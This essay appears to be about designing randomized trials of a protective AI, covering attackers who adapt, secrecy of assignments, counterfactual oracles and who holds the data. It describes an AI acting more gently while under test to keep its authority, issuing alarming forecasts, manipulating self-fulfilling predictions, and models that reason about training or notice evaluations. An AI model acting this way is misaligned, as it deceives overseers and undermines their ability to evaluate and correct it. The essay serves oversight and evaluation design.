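Attackers who know about a trial may choose different targets, and an AI that could lose its authority may act differently during the trial. Either reaction can make the result wrong even if the overseers assign regions at random. Keeping the assignments secret prevents the worst distortions by attackers, though it makes consent harder to obtain. Secrecy works less well against an AI that changes its behaviour, because the AI will soon notice where its actions have no effect.

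### If attackers know where protection is off

Suppose each of 200 regions would have 10 attacks a year without the AI and 12 with it, so the AI does harm. The overseers protect 100 of the regions and publish the list. Attackers then shift three attacks a year from each protected region to an unprotected one.

| | Attacks per protected region | Attacks per unprotected region | Apparent effect of protection |
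|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers ignore the list | 12 | 10 | Adds 2 |
| Attackers use the list | 9 | 13 | Prevents 4 |

The harmful AI now looks useful, and each unprotected region suffers three extra attacks because of the trial.

Attackers could also distort the result in the other direction. A hostile government that wanted to get rid of the AI might attack the protected regions and spare the rest, to make it look as if the AI were creating threats. If the government couldn't tell which regions were protected, its extra attacks would fall about equally on both arms of the trial.

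An experiment with drink-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan suggests that people learn where enforcement is. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy reports that 147 randomly selected police stations held evening checkpoints one to three times a week, while 76 others served as controls. Some stations always used the same high-risk location, and others rotated at random among three. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) found that rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, but fixed ones had no significant effect. Rotation also covered more roads, which might explain part of the difference, but the researchers' statistical model gave clear signs that drivers were learning and adapting.

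Adversaries could learn to exploit a region that stays unprotected for 2.35 years. Rotating which regions lose protection would make this harder, but the trial would then miss effects that are slow to appear.

### If attackers can't tell

Secrecy causes a different error, because attackers who know that a region might be protected may stay away even when it isn't. Unprotected regions then also get some of the AI's benefit. Suppose the AI blocks half of all attempted attacks, and attackers try less often when they are more likely to encounter it.

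| | Attempts per region | Successful attacks per protected region | Successful attacks per unprotected region |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI anywhere | 10 | – | 10 |
| Secret trial, half the regions protected | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| AI in every region | 6 | 3 | – |

The trial would show that protection prevents 4 successful attacks per region. Protecting every region prevents 7 per region compared with having no AI. The trial's estimate would leave out the other 3 because deterrence also reduces attacks in the unprotected regions.

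Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car so that police can find the car if it's stolen, has this kind of effect. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* explains that visible precautions such as deadbolt locks may shift crime to people without them, while hidden ones can protect everyone because criminals don't know who has them. Auto theft fell sharply where Lojack was available. But installing Lojack doesn't make that car less likely to be stolen, so a trial that compared cars with and without it in the same city would have found no effect on theft.

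Secrecy can hide provocation in the same way, because attackers who can't tell which regions the AI protects may retaliate in both arms.

The double lottery described earlier would partly solve this problem. The overseers could announce that the AI protects half the regions in some groups and none in others, without saying which half. In the table above, there would be 8 attempts per region in the partly protected groups and 10 in the unprotected groups, which would reveal the deterrence. This works only if attackers believe the announcement and don't move between groups.

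### Announcing the odds but not the draw

Security planners already use unpredictable protection. In a security game, a mathematical model of attack and defence, the defender assigns a probability to each patrol plan, then draws one at random. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) explains that the attacker may know the probabilities but not which plan the defender has drawn.

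A program called ARMOR began using this method at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007 to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes similar systems for US air marshals and for the Coast Guard in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

These systems are a precedent for keeping the draw secret, but not for withholding available protection. An airport has too few dogs to search everywhere, so the lottery only decides who goes without, as in the Homebase trial. If a protective AI could closely inspect only some networks each night, its overseers could also choose which ones by lottery.

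*AI for Social Impact* (2020) explains that ARMOR was also hard to evaluate because security incidents are so rare. Police seized significantly more guns and drugs after ARMOR was introduced, but that could mean better searches, more smuggling or both. TRUSTS schedules patrols to inspect fares on the Los Angeles Metro. Fare dodging is far more common than terrorism, and *Human-Agent Decision-making* reports that researchers could run a much larger field evaluation with TRUSTS.

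### What secrecy costs

The overseers could tell everyone about the trial and the odds, and keep only the result of the draw secret. Each regional government would then agree to an even chance of losing protection without learning whether it had. Patients in a double-blind drug trial accept a similar arrangement.

Keeping the draw secret would stop people from preparing. A region that knew its protection was off could post extra guards or disconnect its pumping stations from the internet. The overseers could give backup power to home ventilator patients in every region, which would reveal nothing about the draw, but they couldn't afford every precaution everywhere. A government would also find it harder to decide whether to withdraw from the trial, because it wouldn't know what risk its residents were facing.

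Hiding the whole trial would be much worse, since nobody could refuse to take part. TikTok did this when it withheld a safety feature from some users without telling them.

Keeping the draw secret also gives engineers in both arms the same reason to take care. If only the unprotected regions knew their status, their engineers might work harder than usual, making the AI look less useful than it is. Even with secrecy, both arms may be safer than usual, so the trial could still understate how many attacks the AI normally prevents or provokes.

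Over a long trial, attackers may work out which regions the AI is protecting, even if the assignment is kept secret. Suppose the AI blocks 90% of intrusions and a region's ordinary defences block 20%. An attacker who starts out thinking protection is as likely to be on as off, and then succeeds twice in a row, can be 98% sure that it is off. The overseers should therefore track attempted attacks month by month. If attempts fall in protected regions while rising in unprotected ones, attackers have probably learned which regions are protected, and the data from earlier months will be more reliable.

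### An AI with a stake in the result

A protective AI whose authority depends on the trial has a reason to act more gently until the trial ends. Suppose it normally provokes 3 attacks per region per year, but only 1 during the trial because it avoids its most forceful actions. The overseers would measure 1 and might extend its authority, after which the rate would return to 3. The AI's developers could cause the same problem by tuning it for the trial.

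Comparing the AI's actions before, during and after the trial would help to detect whether it acted more gently only while being tested. The overseers could also limit its authority afterwards to the kinds of action it took during the trial, which would prevent it from returning to harsher ones. Or they could continue the testing indefinitely by withholding a few low-risk protections. If the AI then behaved well only because it might be under test, people would still benefit from the good behaviour.

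The AI would also have a reason to forecast disaster in the unprotected regions. If the overseers restored protection after every alarming forecast, nobody would find out whether the forecasts were right. The overseers should act on a forecast only if people can confirm the danger from other evidence, the same standard they should use to judge equipoise.

There is limited evidence that current models can reason about consequences like these. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts of standard tests at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. In them, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make it more likely in future models, and took this into account when deciding how to act. The researchers hadn't tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tests didn't mention training.

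GLM-5.3 seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended, but Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve bad goals. Højmark and Newman suspect that it grew out of the model's habit of thinking about how to earn reward during training. Apollo detected the reasoning in only one or two of every thousand test runs, according to a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Misaligned!*

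None of this shows that a model would distort a trial to keep its authority, because GLM-5.3 was reasoning about its training and had no such authority to lose. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that a related problem, models' awareness of being tested, has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

### Rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads

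Random withholding could also help remove an AI's incentive to make misleading forecasts. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. Such an AI could still influence the world through its answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an oracle that forecasts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If investors trust the forecast, the company may collapse, and the oracle then receives the top score for accuracy.

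Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, o, to a question about some future quantity, F.
2. With a small probability, an erasure occurs. Nobody reads the answer, and an automated system waits to see what F turns out to be and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

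The reward is:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score for reporting the true expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)², which penalizes the oracle by the square of its error.

Suppose a region will have 10 attacks if nobody reads the forecast, but a public forecast of 20 would start an arms race that led to 20 attacks. An oracle that was always rewarded for accuracy could get a perfect score by forecasting 20. Under the formula, a forecast of 20 earns 0 if people read it and −100 if they don't. A forecast of 10 earns 0 either way, so the oracle has no reason to start the arms race.

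Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hid the forecast, company number i earned 26 − i. When people saw the forecast, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 after an erasure earned 7.8 if people saw a forecast of 6.

The network learned only from cases in which its forecast was erased before anyone saw it, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error in the other cases stayed above zero because it was forecasting what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Once it did that perfectly, a company's actual profit after a public forecast would be 30% higher than the forecast.

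### From an oracle to a protective AI

Unlike an oracle, which only answers questions, a protective AI could change the number of attacks in a region even if nobody read its forecast. The formula therefore wouldn't remove its incentive to make a forecast come true through its own actions. The overseers could use the method for a separate forecasting system that had no power to act.

The automated scoring also has to be safe from manipulation. Participants in the online discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* object that this merely shifts the difficulty to building a scoring system that a superintelligent AI couldn't corrupt.

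Armstrong and O'Rourke add that after an answer is erased, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict that people would read the second one's answer, and would then forecast a world in which people had been warned. Similarly, if a region whose forecast was withheld bought one from another company's AI, the overseers wouldn't learn what happens without a warning.

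The method is very slow for rare disasters. Suppose the overseers request one forecast a year for each of the 200 regions and erase 1% of them, or two a year. At a rate of 0.001 catastrophes per region-year, a catastrophe would follow an erased forecast once every 500 years. Erasing half the forecasts would shorten the interval to 10 years, but 100 regions would then get no warning each year. Minor attacks are much more suitable, since about 10 would follow each erased forecast for the network to learn from.

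Participants in the online discussion suggest training the oracle on past data first, then using erasures to keep it up to date. But there may be little past data on catastrophes. For questions whose answers take too long to check, Everitt and colleagues describe having two AIs debate and a person reward the more convincing one. This gives quick feedback, but the winner may still be wrong.

### Does an unread forecast describe the wrong world?

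Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer. That assumption is false once someone reads the answer, so the answer "describes the wrong world" if the outcome depends on what people believe. In the company experiment, when an investor reads a forecast of 6, the profit will be 7.8.

An alternative is to ask for a forecast that will still be right after people have read it. For that company, the forecast would be 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. But many questions have several such answers. In Heitzig's example, telling investors that a start-up has a 10% chance of success makes the chance 10%, and telling them 90% makes it 90%. An oracle that picks one of these answers decides the founder's future, and it might learn to pick the one that suits its own goals.

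Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values according to a fixed rule, so it has no choice about what to report. It must report the smallest set that contains exactly the outcomes that could follow if people adopted some part of the set as their own forecast. For simple questions, under a mild assumption about how people react, the set is a range from what would happen with no answer to the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by repeatedly updating the forecast. For the company above, the range would be 6 to 10.5.

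The objection is serious for people who use forecasts to plan. A region deciding how many guards to hire needs to know how many attacks to expect after everyone has seen the forecast. But the overseers of a trial want to compare what happens with warnings to what happens without them, and an unread forecast gives them the second half of that comparison. If an accurate oracle forecasts 10 attacks without a warning, and regions that receive the warning have 12, the warning has added about 2.

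### Who should hold the draw and the data?

The person who assigns the regions shouldn't be able to favour either result, and neither should the people who count the attacks. In Milwaukee, police didn't know whether they would have to arrest a suspect until a researcher opened a sealed envelope. A protective AI's overseers could record its forecasts and proposed actions before an independent body randomly assigns the regions.

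The order also matters for the oracle. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, on a closely related method that randomly chooses which of an AI's outputs to check after the AI has produced them. If the AI can't predict the choice, there can be no noticeable difference between checked and unchecked cases, so good behaviour in the checked cases implies good behaviour in the unchecked ones.

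This protection is weaker when a region keeps the same assignment for years. The AI still monitors the unprotected regions, so it will see that its proposed actions there have no effect. The overseers can hide the draw from it before the trial, but not for the whole trial. They should therefore give most weight to forecasts the AI made before the trial.

Only the monitoring board needs to hold both the full list of assignments and the records of attacks while the trial is running.

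| Who | Which regions are protected | Records of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent body that makes the draw | All | None |
| Independent body that counts attacks | None | All |
| Monitoring board | All | All |
| Emergency officers | Their own region | Their own region |
| AI's developers | None until the end | None until the end |

The emergency officers must know when protection is off so they can restore it in time, which makes them a possible source of leaks. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) notes that attackers may act without knowing the defender's strategy if the defences are hard to observe and no insiders can help them. Telling each officer about only one region would limit what a single insider could reveal.

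The full list would show attackers where to strike, so the body that makes the draw should keep it offline, and the overseers should have a plan to restore protection everywhere if anyone steals it. Before the trial begins, that body can publish a digital fingerprint of the list. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the assignments, but after the overseers have restored protection and released the list, anyone can use it to check that nobody has changed the assignments.
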